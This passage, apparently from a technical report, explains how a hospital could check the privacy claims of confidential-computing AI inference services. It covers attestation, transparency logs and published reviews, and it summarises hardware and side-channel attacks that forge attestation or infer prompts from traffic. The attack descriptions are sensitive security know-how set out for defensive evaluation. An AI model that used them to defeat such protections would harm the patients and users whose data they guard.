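The hospital can't see what is running on a provider's server, so it can't tell whether the provider has switched to a retrained model or whether the server retains data from requests. Remote attestation solves part of this problem. The server's hardware signs a statement of which software the server has loaded, and the hospital checks the statement before it sends a letter.

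In practice, the server has to decrypt the hospital's letters to process them. Homomorphic encryption would let it work on the encrypted text, but is still far too slow for language models. *OpenPcc* cites a system that produces about 0.2 tokens a second, so a 300-token summary would take 25 minutes. Because the server can read the letters, the hospital needs to know what else it might do with them.

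### From a key in the chip to a decrypted request

The details differ between chip makers, but an exchange typically works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Nobody, including the machine's owner, is supposed to be able to read the secret key.
2. When the machine starts, code fixed in the chip hashes the first program before running it. That program hashes the next one, and so on up to the model server. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
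3. The model server creates a new pair of keys in protected memory. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a request, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves that memory.
4. The hospital's gateway sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the challenge and a hash of the server's public key.
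6. The gateway checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the challenge is its own, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
7. If everything matches, the gateway encrypts the letter with the server's public key and sends it.

The chip keeps the measurements in a register that software can add to but can't overwrite. Each time a program loads, the chip computes

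new value = H(old value, H(program)),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. A malicious program that loads late can add further entries, but it can't return the register to the value it had before the program loaded.

The signed report includes a hash of the public key so that the gateway can check that the key it received belongs to the server that the report describes. *OpenPcc* describes how, without this check, an attacker on the network could pass on a real server's report but substitute a different key, and then read everything the hospital sends.

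The challenge stops someone from reusing an old report. Without it, an attacker who once copied a server's private key could keep presenting the matching report long after the provider had fixed the fault that exposed the key. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists a lack of freshness guarantees in remote attestation among its high-severity findings.

The gateway must also be strict about which machines it approves. The client software in the *OpenPcc* prototype rejects machines with debugging switched on, but accepts those that Intel's verification service classes as "OutOfDate", meaning they lack current security fixes. Accepting them keeps the service running while operators install updates, but a hospital should set a deadline after which it refuses them.

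In another arrangement, a key management service holds a decryption key and releases it only to approved software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes this for model weights. The protected program sends the service an attestation report that contains a temporary public key. The service checks the report, uses the temporary key to encrypt the decryption key, and sends back the result. The hospital could protect stored letters the same way, so that only an approved version of the assistant could open them.

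Whoever can edit the list of approved software can defeat this protection. In the white paper's example, an attacker takes over an administrator's account on Amazon's cloud, changes the key service's policy and decrypts the weights. Running the key service on the model owner's own machine, or inside the protected area, avoids that risk, but the service is then harder to build correctly. To protect its own letters, the hospital should make sure the provider's administrators can't change the policy.

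### How an accelerator joins the protected area

The attestation report usually comes from the main processor, but most of the model's computation happens on a GPU, a separate device with its own memory. If only the processor were protected, the data in a request would leave the protected area when it was sent to the GPU.

In *OpenPcc*, the model server runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, which encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the host system can't read it. The virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the H100 GPU, collects an attestation report from both the processor and the GPU, and sends the two reports to Intel's verification service, which returns a single signed token. The client uses the token to check the GPU's model and firmware measurements, and whether secure boot is on and debugging is off.

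Some accelerators have no hardware support for confidential computing. An operator can reserve one for the protected area by blocking all other programs from accessing it, but data then crosses the connection between them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement isn't completely secure.

A model with 70 billion parameters needs at least two GPUs of 80 GB each, so data about the letter must also be protected as it passes between them. *Confidential Inference Systems* leaves the security of those connections out of its scope, and *OpenPcc* tested a model with eight billion parameters on a single GPU. A hospital that wants a larger model should ask whether the provider attests every GPU and encrypts the links between them.

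The hardware protection slows the server only slightly. *OpenPcc* compared its system with the same server without the protection, using 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The time to the first token rose by a median of 6.73%, and generation speed fell by a median of 3.78%. The largest increase in the time to the first token was 28.9%, for single prompts of 32 tokens. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the longest tested, the GPU's own work took up most of the time and the relative slowdown was much smaller. The protection would probably also have little effect on the hospital's 10,000-token requests, though all the test machines ran on one physical computer, which hides network delays.

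Attestation took about two seconds, but the client can reuse the result until the token expires after about five minutes. The hospital's nurses send a request every 18 seconds on average, so one attestation would cover about 17 requests and add an average of about 0.12 seconds to each. However, if the client reuses the token, the hospital might not learn of a problem with the machine until the token expires.

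### Why a matching hash isn't enough

A provider could write a model server that copies every letter to a file, run it on genuine hardware, and give the hospital a valid attestation report. The hash in the report identifies the program, but somebody has to read the code to learn what the program does.

The provider can publish the source code or let chosen auditors see it in private. But chips run binaries, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code, and a dishonest provider could publish harmless source and run something else. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same binary. The hospital's auditors can then compile the published code and compare the resulting binary's hash with the one in the attestation report.

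Many ordinary builds fail this test for mundane reasons, such as the compiler writing the current time into the file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the finished program. Where that isn't possible, they suggest comparing the binary with the source using analysis tools, or using a program that an independent party has built and checked. They also recommend including as little third-party code as possible, since a fault in any library inside the protected area could expose the letters.

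Apple publishes the binaries for Private Cloud Compute (PCC) but only part of the source code. *OpenPcc* notes that outsiders can therefore confirm which software runs but can't rebuild it. They can still find a hidden logging function by studying the binary, though this takes much longer than reading the source.

The measurements also have to include everything that can change the program's behaviour. If the server reads a settings file after the chip has taken its measurements, an operator could turn on logging in that file without changing the hash. *OpenPcc* names only the hash of the firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine, in its list of the prototype's CPU checks. Its security analysis, however, also relies on measurements of the operating system and application. A hospital's auditor would need to confirm that the client checks all of these measurements.

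### How a transparency log works

A provider could also show auditors one approved version of the software and send the hospital's requests to another that has its own valid hash. A transparency log makes this harder. The provider adds the hash of every release to a public list that it can't secretly change, and the hospital's gateway refuses any server whose measurements aren't on the list.

The gateway can check that an entry is in the log without downloading the whole log. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the other hash in the pair at each level. The gateway hashes the entry, combines the result with the supplied hashes in order, and checks that the final hash matches the published root.

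Since 2^20 = 1,048,576, a log of about a million entries has 20 levels. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the proof takes

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes,

while a list of a million hashes would take 32 MB. Doubling the number of entries adds only one more hash. A log of software releases is likely to be much shorter, and with 1,000 entries the proof takes 10 hashes, or 320 bytes.

A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, so the operator can't delete an embarrassing release unnoticed. But the operator could keep two logs and show one to the hospital and the other to researchers. To catch this, the hospital has to compare its root with the root others received, or rely on independent witnesses who sign each root.

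Apple promises to publish each PCC release within 90 days of logging it, or when the related software updates become available, whichever comes first. Devices could therefore send data for weeks to software that only Apple has examined. The log still deters cheating, because a researcher who later found code that copied user data would have permanent evidence of it.

### Why nobody should be able to choose the machine

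An attacker may break into one machine even if its software is sound, for instance by tampering with the hardware. How much the attacker learns depends on whether they can choose whose requests go to that machine. If the hospital's 2,000 daily requests are spread at random over 1,000 machines, the compromised machine receives about two a day. An attacker who can steer requests could send that machine every letter about the local councillor in bed 12.

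Apple therefore designed PCC so that the load balancer doesn't know who sent a request. The user's device sends the encrypted request through a relay run by another company. The relay knows the device's network address but can't read the request, and it removes the address before passing the request to Apple's load balancer.

The service still has to check that the user is entitled to use it, which PCC does with blind signatures. The device masks a random number, Apple signs the masked number without seeing the original, and the device removes the mask, leaving a valid signature on the original number. When the device later presents that number as a single-use token, Apple can confirm its own signature but can't tell which user it signed for.

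Each device also encrypts its request so that only a small group of machines can decrypt it. If the group had 10 machines out of 1,000, a single compromised machine could decrypt at most about 1% of requests. Apple says outsiders can check the load balancer's choices statistically, which would help reveal whether it kept favouring certain machines.

Operators can undo this anonymity by accident or on purpose. If a server gives one user an encryption key that nobody else has, it can recognise that user by the key. Trail of Bits found two problems of this type in Meta's system, where changing the keys could de-anonymise users, and rated both medium severity. Users therefore need a way to check that everyone has received the same keys.

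Anonymity also makes some misuse harder to find. If a provider can't link requests to an account, it can't tell that one person sent 300 variations of a refused prompt. If the provider adds monitoring to catch this, the hospital has another component to examine. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists abuse-monitoring systems among the things that users still have to trust, along with hardware manufacturers and the companies that run the relays.

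The hospital's present gateway sends every request under the hospital's own account, which would identify the hospital even if the requests went through an anonymous relay. The hospital could instead buy 60,000 blind-signed tokens a month and spend one on each request, so that the provider would be paid for every request without knowing which ones came from the hospital.

### What outsiders can inspect in each system

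The table gives the position of each system as of the date in its second column.

| System | Status | What checks the attestation | What outsiders can inspect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC on Apple chips | Introduced in 2024 | User's device | Log, binaries, part of the source | Inspect the software; trust Apple's hardware |
| Apple's PCC on Google Cloud | Announced 8 June 2026; protections phased in over the summer | User's device | Hardware ledger and open-source host software; Apple promised all binaries | Inspect what has been published; trust the chip makers |
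| Google's Private AI Compute | Reviewed and public in November 2025 | Google's internal systems | Hashes of binaries, review summary | Trust |
| Meta's Private Processing | Announced in April 2025; reviews dated August 2025 | User's app | Review reports, proofs that software is logged | Inspect in part; trust the rest |
| Anthropic's confidential inference | Design paper, June 2025 | User's software or a key service | The design | Trust, unless a provider publishes its code |
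| OpenAI's Private Inference | Closed alpha test from 25 November 2026 | Not disclosed | Nothing technical | Trust |
| *OpenPcc* | Research prototype, 2026 | User's software | All the project's source code | Inspect the software; trust the chip makers |

Apple runs the service on its own servers and also makes the chip that reports which software they are running. *OpenPcc* describes this as a weakness, because an insider who compromised Apple's hardware could produce false reports. Apple tries to limit the risk by photographing components at high resolution during manufacture, fitting a tamper switch and having an outside observer monitor the checks in its data centres.

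PCC on Google Cloud spreads this trust across vendors. Apple requires at least two attestation keys from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised, so a false report from one vendor's chip wouldn't be enough to pass the check. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists the hardware as Intel processors, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

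Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the machines in this part of PCC. Without one, an attacker could buy a genuine server, attach probes to it and obtain valid attestation reports. A machine that isn't in the ledger can't pass as part of the fleet. Apple keeps attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. Apple's devices accept only PCC software that Apple has approved, so Google can't substitute its own version.

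In Google's Private AI Compute, Google rather than the user's phone checks the server's attestation. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the phone relies on a fixed public key. A Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers with a valid authorisation. Another Google system, Borg Prime, issues that authorisation after checking the server's attestation. The phone never sees the attestation report, so it has to rely on Google's check.

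In November 2025 Google published the hashes of the server programs, but not the programs themselves, before putting the programs into service. Google called an outside auditor's approval of the design a first step and promised more attestation that outsiders could check. It planned to let experts examine attestation evidence from both the phone and the server.

Meta's system uses AMD's protected virtual machines and NVIDIA's GPUs. NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed the system, examined proofs that Meta had logged both the machine images and the instructions it gives the model. Logging the instructions is useful because they can change what a model does without changing its code or weights.

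The Anthropic row calls for caution because the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes two ways to handle requests, and in one of them the cloud company decrypts the text before it enters the protected area. A hospital whose supplier says it follows the paper would need to ask which one the supplier chose.

Apple, Google and Meta built these systems for their own devices and apps, so OpenAI's Private Inference is the closest to what the hospital wants to buy. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI first presented it on 29 September and describes its hardware as "attested confidential environments". According to ITHome, OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it built the system, who was testing it or when it would launch. An OpenAI employee said the company was acquiring more confidential computing capacity to expand it.

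Hospitals with their own engineers can also study open designs. TikTok published the code for one, Private Verifiable Compute, in December 2025 (Sun and Guzzo, 2026, *Private AI*). *Introducing OpenPCC* (Mortensen, 2025) presents a system from the company Confident Security that appears to be separate from the similarly named research prototype.

### What independent reviewers found

Google hired NCC Group to review Private AI Compute between April and September 2025. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, including 15 on the public report. They examined the overall design, the encrypted connections, the relay, the transparency log and the settings for crash dumps. They didn't review the phone apps that use the service or the AMD-based platform that isolates most of the servers.

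The consultants' most notable privacy finding was that someone who can see when requests enter and leave the relay may be able to match them by timing and so identify a user. They rated the exploitability as low. Google replied that the system's many users create enough noise to make this difficult. That argument is reasonable at busy times but weaker in the middle of the night, when a nurse's request might be one of only a few.

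They also found ways to overload parts of the system. One protocol didn't bind all of a connection's messages together, which can help an attacker interfere with the connection. Google said it was fixing two of the overload problems and working on the other findings.

More importantly for the hospital, Anderson and colleagues found that Google had strongly limited what a rogue employee could do, but that Google as an organisation could still expose user data if it decided to. For example, it could make Borg Prime authorise a modified server that sent copies of the data elsewhere. They considered some power of this kind unavoidable because Google designs and builds the chips that process the text.

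Meta commissioned two reviews of Private Processing, one by NCC Group and one by Trail of Bits. According to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*, NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review and judged the system's privacy to be strong, but warned about what it still depended on. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 21 findings in the NCC Group review and 28 in the Trail of Bits review.

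Trail of Bits rated eight of its 28 findings high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the high-severity ones could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. One low-severity finding was that the app could log sensitive data on the user's own phone, where attesting the server gives no protection.

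*WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (CyberInsider, 2026) reports that Meta addressed all the issues before release. "Addressed" can include minor problems that a company explains but does not fix, so the hospital should read the result for each finding in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). The eight serious findings are a good argument for outside review, because the system already had protected hardware and attestation when the reviewers found them.

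The companies paid for these reviews and agreed on their scope, and each review covers the software as it was when the review was done. NCC Group's report on Google gives the exact version of the connection library it examined. The hospital can compare this with the version now in use, if the provider publishes it. A transparency log would show that the software had changed since the review, but somebody would still have to examine the new version.

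### How far formal proof has reached

Reviewers can miss faults that a formal proof would rule out, but so far researchers have managed such proofs mainly for small programs with precise specifications.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to memory and hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues proved a version of noninterference for it, which means that if an administrator configures the kernel correctly, programs in separate compartments can't pass information to each other through the storage it controls, however those programs behave. The proof doesn't cover information that leaks through timing.

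Researchers have also proved properties of communication protocols, including TLS 1.3, which protects most web traffic. Many of these proofs cover only the design, so a program that implements the protocol badly can still leak data. In 2022 Xupeng Li and colleagues verified an early version of the firmware that manages protected memory in Arm's confidential-computing design. Apple published a blueprint in May 2026 for formally verifying corecrypto, its library of cryptographic functions.

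These results cover only a small part of the software that handles a request. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or one for every 435 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, and GPU drivers, operating systems and inference engines together contain many millions. Better tools would reduce the effort, but these programs change every few weeks, and each change can invalidate part of a proof.

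The model itself is hard to verify for a different reason. Nobody can write an exact specification of a good summary, but a proof about retention may not need one. The proof could allow for the model and the inference engine doing anything, as *PerMIT* does for agents, and show only that they have nowhere to keep a letter after a request ends. A small verified kernel could ensure this by confining them to one compartment and erasing it after each request.

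The GPU is the main obstacle to this plan. It reads and writes the computer's memory without the kernel checking each access, whereas the seL4 proofs assume that devices either can't do this or can be trusted. Hardware can restrict which memory a GPU can reach, but the proof would then have to cover that hardware and the software that configures it. The proof would also have to cover the GPU's own memory, where the server keeps most of its data about the letter.

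## What has to be trusted even when attestation succeeds

Suppose the hospital's checks all pass. The report has a valid signature, its measurements match the transparency log, and auditors have read the source code and rebuilt the software from it. The letter can still leak after the gateway sends it, because a valid signature shows only that somebody with the right key signed the report, and a hash of the software doesn't cover the chip, the building, or the network. Engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold.

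### Assumptions behind a valid report

| Assumption | Who could break it | What they would gain | How someone might notice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip has no flaw or back door | Its designer or manufacturer, or anyone who finds a flaw | Access to any machine with that chip | Outside researchers test the chip, often years later | Trust |
| Only genuine chips can use the signing keys | An insider at the vendor, or anyone who extracts a key | Valid reports for unprotected machines | One key turns up in two places | Trust |
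| The firmware is correct and up to date | The cloud host, or the vendor's programmers by mistake | Protected memory, forged reports | The vendor publishes a warning | Inspect the version; trust the rest |
| Nobody has tampered with the machine | Data-centre staff, or someone handling the delivery | Keys, or the text on that machine | Inspections and tamper switches | Trust, unless someone inspects |
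| The report describes the machine that gets the letter | An attacker on the network with a compromised machine | Diverted letters | The machine isn't on an approved list | Inspect, if there is a list |
| Timing and traffic reveal nothing | Anyone who can watch the network or share the machine | The topic of a request, sometimes its words | Rarely, since watching leaves no trace | Constrain, with fixed sizes and times |
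| The approved code does what its readers think | A careless or dishonest programmer, or an attacker who spots the mistake | Whatever the code can reach | Outsiders read and run the code | Inspect |

The hospital has the least control over the chip and its keys. Trail of Bits pointed out in 2024 that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have similar power over their own chips.

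An honest vendor can also lose control of a key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the signing keys of an AMD Milan server processor. AMD's chips derive a different signing key for each firmware version, so that a machine with old, flawed firmware can't pass as an updated one. Somebody with the root secret could compute the newer keys, and the hospital would receive a valid report from a machine that appeared fully patched.

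A report can also be genuine but describe the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the encryption that protects web traffic. An attacker could silently divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems. The tests don't directly cover a gateway that encrypts each letter to a key named in the report, but that design also fails if someone has copied the matching private key from its machine.

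### Physical attacks on protected memory

A protected virtual machine keeps much of its data in ordinary memory modules outside the processor. The processor encrypts this data, so a technician who pulls out a module gets only ciphertext. In 2025 and 2026 researchers showed that this encryption is much weaker against someone who can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot.

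They attacked Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. In the table, the details of Battering RAM come from KU Leuven and Intel, and those of WireTap from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The details of TEE.fail come from *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), and those of DDRop from SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

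| Attack | Products | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Limited physical access | Under €50 | Read and write access to memory that SGX protects |
| WireTap, autumn 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Physical access | Under $1,000 | An attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
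| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and server SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Under $200 | Full control of virtual machines on TDX and forged reports; less on AMD |

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail largely to one design choice. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose a block of memory holds either "HIV clinic" or "other clinic". An observer who can't decrypt the block sees one of two ciphertexts, and once they learn what one of them means, they can read every later value.

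An older version of SGX for personal computers prevented this by changing the encryption at every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this protection when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The older version couldn't have held a 140 GB model.

DDRop exploits a different gap, which exists because the processor doesn't check that the encrypted data it reads is the latest version. If an interposer discards a write, the processor keeps working with old data, which The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes as replaying stale data. The researchers, who include staff from Google, published their design and code.

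Physical attacks are also far cheaper than vendors' customers had assumed. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment to watch the memory connection, but built their own from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

TEE.fail is the most worrying of these attacks for the hospital because it lets an attacker forge attestation reports. The researchers took a key from an Intel machine with "UpToDate" status, the best Intel's service gives, and used it to sign reports for unprotected software. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. Together, these let them run a language model chat program outside any protected area while it passed NVIDIA's confidential computing checks.

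### Testing the vendors' reply

The chip makers replied that physical attacks lie outside their threat model, the list of attackers a product should withstand. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its server memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers, as it had stated in 2021. It said it wouldn't issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and recommended an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position for chips with DDR5 memory. Intel and AMD gave the same answer to DDRop, which a simple software update can't fix.

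Intel's documents disclosed this limit, but some descriptions of the technology omit it. RAND repeats a claim by Vaultody, a digital-asset company, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The 2025 attacks contradict that claim for the most widely used server chips.

The vendors' reply is reasonable if a hospital is worried about remote hackers, other customers on the same machine or an administrator working from home, since none of them can physically reach the memory slots. It doesn't help a hospital that wants protection from the data-centre operator, who employs the technicians and controls the host software and so has everything that TEE.fail and DDRop require. Chuang and colleagues make the same objection on behalf of customers who use these chips to avoid trusting the operator.

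The operator and the AI provider may be different companies. If the provider rents machines from a large cloud company, the provider's staff can't fit an interposer, and the cloud company's staff may have no interest in discharge letters. An attack would then require the two companies to cooperate, or a government to compel the cloud company. A provider that runs its own data centre could carry out the attack alone. The hospital should therefore ask who can enter the server room as well as which chip the servers use.

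A key stolen from one server works anywhere, so guarding the building where the hospital's letters are processed isn't enough either. An attacker could buy a server and extract its key, which is the risk that Apple's ledger of machines guards against. The attacker would still have to divert the hospital's letters, but a dishonest provider already receives them. Unless the gateway checks which physical machine a key belongs to, the hospital depends on the security of every server of that type in the world.

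### Attacks that need no physical access

Some recent attacks on AMD's chips fall within AMD's own threat model. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. The attacker is the cloud host, who doesn't need physical access to the machine or any code running inside the victim's virtual machine. The researchers report that the attack worked every time.

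AMD tells customers not to trust the motherboard's firmware, since the cloud host controls it. Researchers found that AMD's protection nevertheless relied on that firmware to lock some settings at startup. If the firmware left them unlocked, the host could prevent the chip from setting up the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, even though the chip reported that the setup had succeeded. The host could then read and change protected memory, turn on debugging after the customer had checked the attestation, or forge attestation reports.

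The researchers told AMD in August 2025, and AMD issued firmware updates for three generations of its processors. A malicious host that found the flaw during the eight months before publication could have passed the hospital's checks. Fixing this flaw evidently didn't rule out others in the same part of the chip. XCA's *Mior* (2026), published in September, presents another software-only attack that misdirects the same internal connections and can also forge valid reports.

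Meta's and Google's private AI services both use AMD's protected virtual machines, so a hospital considering either should ask how soon the operator installs firmware updates. Refusing machines with outdated firmware protects the hospital from flaws AMD has fixed, but an attacker who has the chip's root secret could still falsely claim to be running a newer version.

### CVE-2026-20685 in Apple's Private Cloud Compute

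Even if a machine has sound hardware and runs exactly the software its owner approved, that software can contain a mistake. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found one in PCC. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) gives his account.

When a PCC node starts, a program called darwin-init downloads and installs other parts of the system. It has full control of the machine and runs before the usual protections are active. One of its functions unpacked archives without checking where each file would go, so an attacker's archive could put files outside the intended folder, a common and long-known flaw called path traversal. Apple warns in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) that an attacker "in a privileged network position" might have used the flaw to leak sensitive information.

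Selmanaj used the flaw to redirect a node's logs to his own server. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the logs showed which app had sent each request, the type of task, the number of tokens and the response times. Comments in Apple's code marked some of this information as not to be logged publicly. Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* notes that he never read the content of a request. If the hospital had used such a node, the token counts alone might have revealed which letters came from the HIV clinic.

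He also compared a tampered node with a clean one, and they looked identical in the attestation data he could inspect. Attestation covered the installed software but not the files on the writable disk that could change how it behaved. A settings file can therefore change what a node does without changing the attested hash, which is the risk described in the previous section. A full restart should have erased the planted files, because PCC uses a new disk key each time, but an attacker who still had the same access could have planted them again.

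All of this happened in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, the version of PCC for outside researchers. The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026) says the research reported no compromise of production servers. Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3 and published its notice on 18 May 2026. The notice lists all earlier releases as affected, so the flaw may have existed since 2024. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, scored the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10, though some news reports attribute the score to Apple.

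Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000, the most it offers for an attack on request data from a privileged network position. The case shows that code can pass attestation and still be flawed, but it also supports Apple's decision to publish. Selmanaj could run the real software and read its source, where he found that a function meant to validate the downloads was empty. He would have had much more trouble with a system that publishes only hashes, as Google's Private AI Compute did in November 2025. Nobody outside Google can tell whether that system has fewer such mistakes or whether outsiders can't find them.

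### Leaks from encrypted traffic and memory access

Even flawless software sends its answers over a network that other people can watch. Assistants usually send an answer a few tokens at a time so that the user can start reading before it is finished. Encryption hides the contents, but the hospital's internet provider can still record each packet's size and arrival time.

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) worked out each token's length from the packet sizes and trained a language model to guess the text from those lengths. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 55%. Some providers then began adding random padding to their packets.

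In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried the simpler task of detecting conversations about one topic, money laundering, from packet sizes and times. They tested 28 models, and on many of them their classifiers scored above 98% on a measure where 100% means perfect separation. They estimated that for many models an observer could find 5–20% of the money laundering conversations without any false alarms, even with 10,000 other conversations for each one on that topic.

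The hospital sends 60,000 requests a month, so at that ratio six would concern the target topic. The observer would typically find one or none of them, but could be confident about any request the classifier picked out. The researchers used questions about a single topic, so their result doesn't establish that anyone could tell diagnoses apart in summaries of discharge letters.

McDonald and Bar Or tried random padding, sending tokens in groups and adding fake packets. Each defence made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. The hospital has a stronger option because a nurse can wait for a whole summary. If the server pads every answer to 8 KB and sends it exactly 15 seconds after the request, an observer learns only that somebody asked for a summary. A 300-token answer would normally take about six seconds at 50 tokens a second, so the nurse would wait about nine seconds longer.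 The system must also reject longer answers or split them into a fixed number of parts, because otherwise their size would reveal information about them.

Memory access can leak text in a similar way. A language model starts by looking up each token in a table that has one row of numbers per token. In Llama-3.1-70B, each row takes

8,192 × 2 bytes = 16,384 bytes,

or four standard 4 KB pages of memory. If the table is in the computer's main memory, someone who can see which pages the model reads can identify the token without decrypting anything.

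*I Know What You Said* (Gao et al., 2025) measured the accuracy of a hardware-cache attack like the one described earlier. The recovered output had an average edit distance of 5.2% from the real output, and the recovered input had an average of 17.3% from the real input. The tests used ordinary computers, but encrypting the memory wouldn't by itself prevent such an attack, because encryption hides a row's contents but not its location.

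The server can keep the table in the GPU's memory, where programs on the main processor can't watch each access directly, or it can read the whole table for every token so that every lookup looks the same. The table has about 128,000 rows and takes up 2.1 GB, so a 300-token answer would require reading 630 GB, which adds about two seconds at 300 GB a second.

Attacks on encrypted memory can expose more than customers' requests. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracts a model's weights by observing how its encrypted memory changes. The provider has its own reason to fix such leaks, because its weights are usually worth far more to it than any customer's letters.

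### Ways to reduce and spread the trust

A provider can reduce the amount of software that has to be correct. If reviewers miss one serious flaw in every 10,000 lines, a protected area with a million lines contains 100 of them, and one with 50,000 lines contains five. The real rate depends on the code and the reviewers, who also have more time for each line when there is less code. Even a short piece of code can be wrong, though, and Apple's flaw was in a function that fits on one screen. The chip also still has to be trusted, however little code runs on it.

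Apple's two-vendor rule for PCC on Google Cloud helps if one vendor loses a key. If each vendor independently had a 1% chance of losing a key, the chance that both would lose one would be 0.01%. But the risks aren't fully independent, because DDRop affects Intel and AMD for the same reason, and the same operator controls all the chips in a server. The checks also have to establish that both reports come from the same machine, or an attacker could substitute a report from another machine, as the TEE.fail researchers did with NVIDIA's.

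Others are proposing or adopting methods similar to Apple's ledger of approved machines. Intel suggests that operators identify which machines they control during attestation, and Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects are adopting lists of approved processors or checks that a machine is in a secure cloud. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse its machines across different vendors' protected areas. All these methods let the hospital check whose machine it is using, but they don't protect the hospital from that owner, who can tamper with a machine after adding it to the list.

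Inspectors can check the buildings and the machines in them. Apple (2026) has published a SOC 3 report, a public summary of an outside audit, on its controls over the provisioning of PCC from May 2025 to April 2026. The hospital has to rely on what the auditor saw. If an inspector opened 50 randomly chosen machines out of 1,000 every three months, a single machine that had been permanently tampered with would have about a 19% chance of being opened within a year. The chance would be lower if a technician could remove the interposer before each visit, so the inspector should also check tamper switches and records of who entered the room.

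Bounties pay outsiders to look for flaws that the provider missed. SecurityWeek gives a range of $50,000 to $1 million for PCC. Bounties work best for software that researchers can run themselves, and are much less useful for finding an interposer in a locked data centre. A flaw may also have been in deployed systems for years before anyone finds it. Whoever finds it doesn't have to report it, and a criminal or an intelligence agency may pay more than the bounty.

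## Deleting stored data and testing whether it is gone

An attacker who exploits a flaw that has been hidden for years does less damage if the system holds little data at the time. The hospital therefore has to delete what it no longer needs and check that the deletion worked. Suppose a patient whose letters have passed through the assistant asks the hospital to erase her data. A nurse can delete her reminder in a few seconds, but copies of the letters, and notes the assistant made from them, may be in a dozen other places.

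### The order of work

The hospital can handle the request in five steps:

1. Stop the assistant from writing anything new about the patient, so that a background job doesn't summarise a letter while staff are deleting it.
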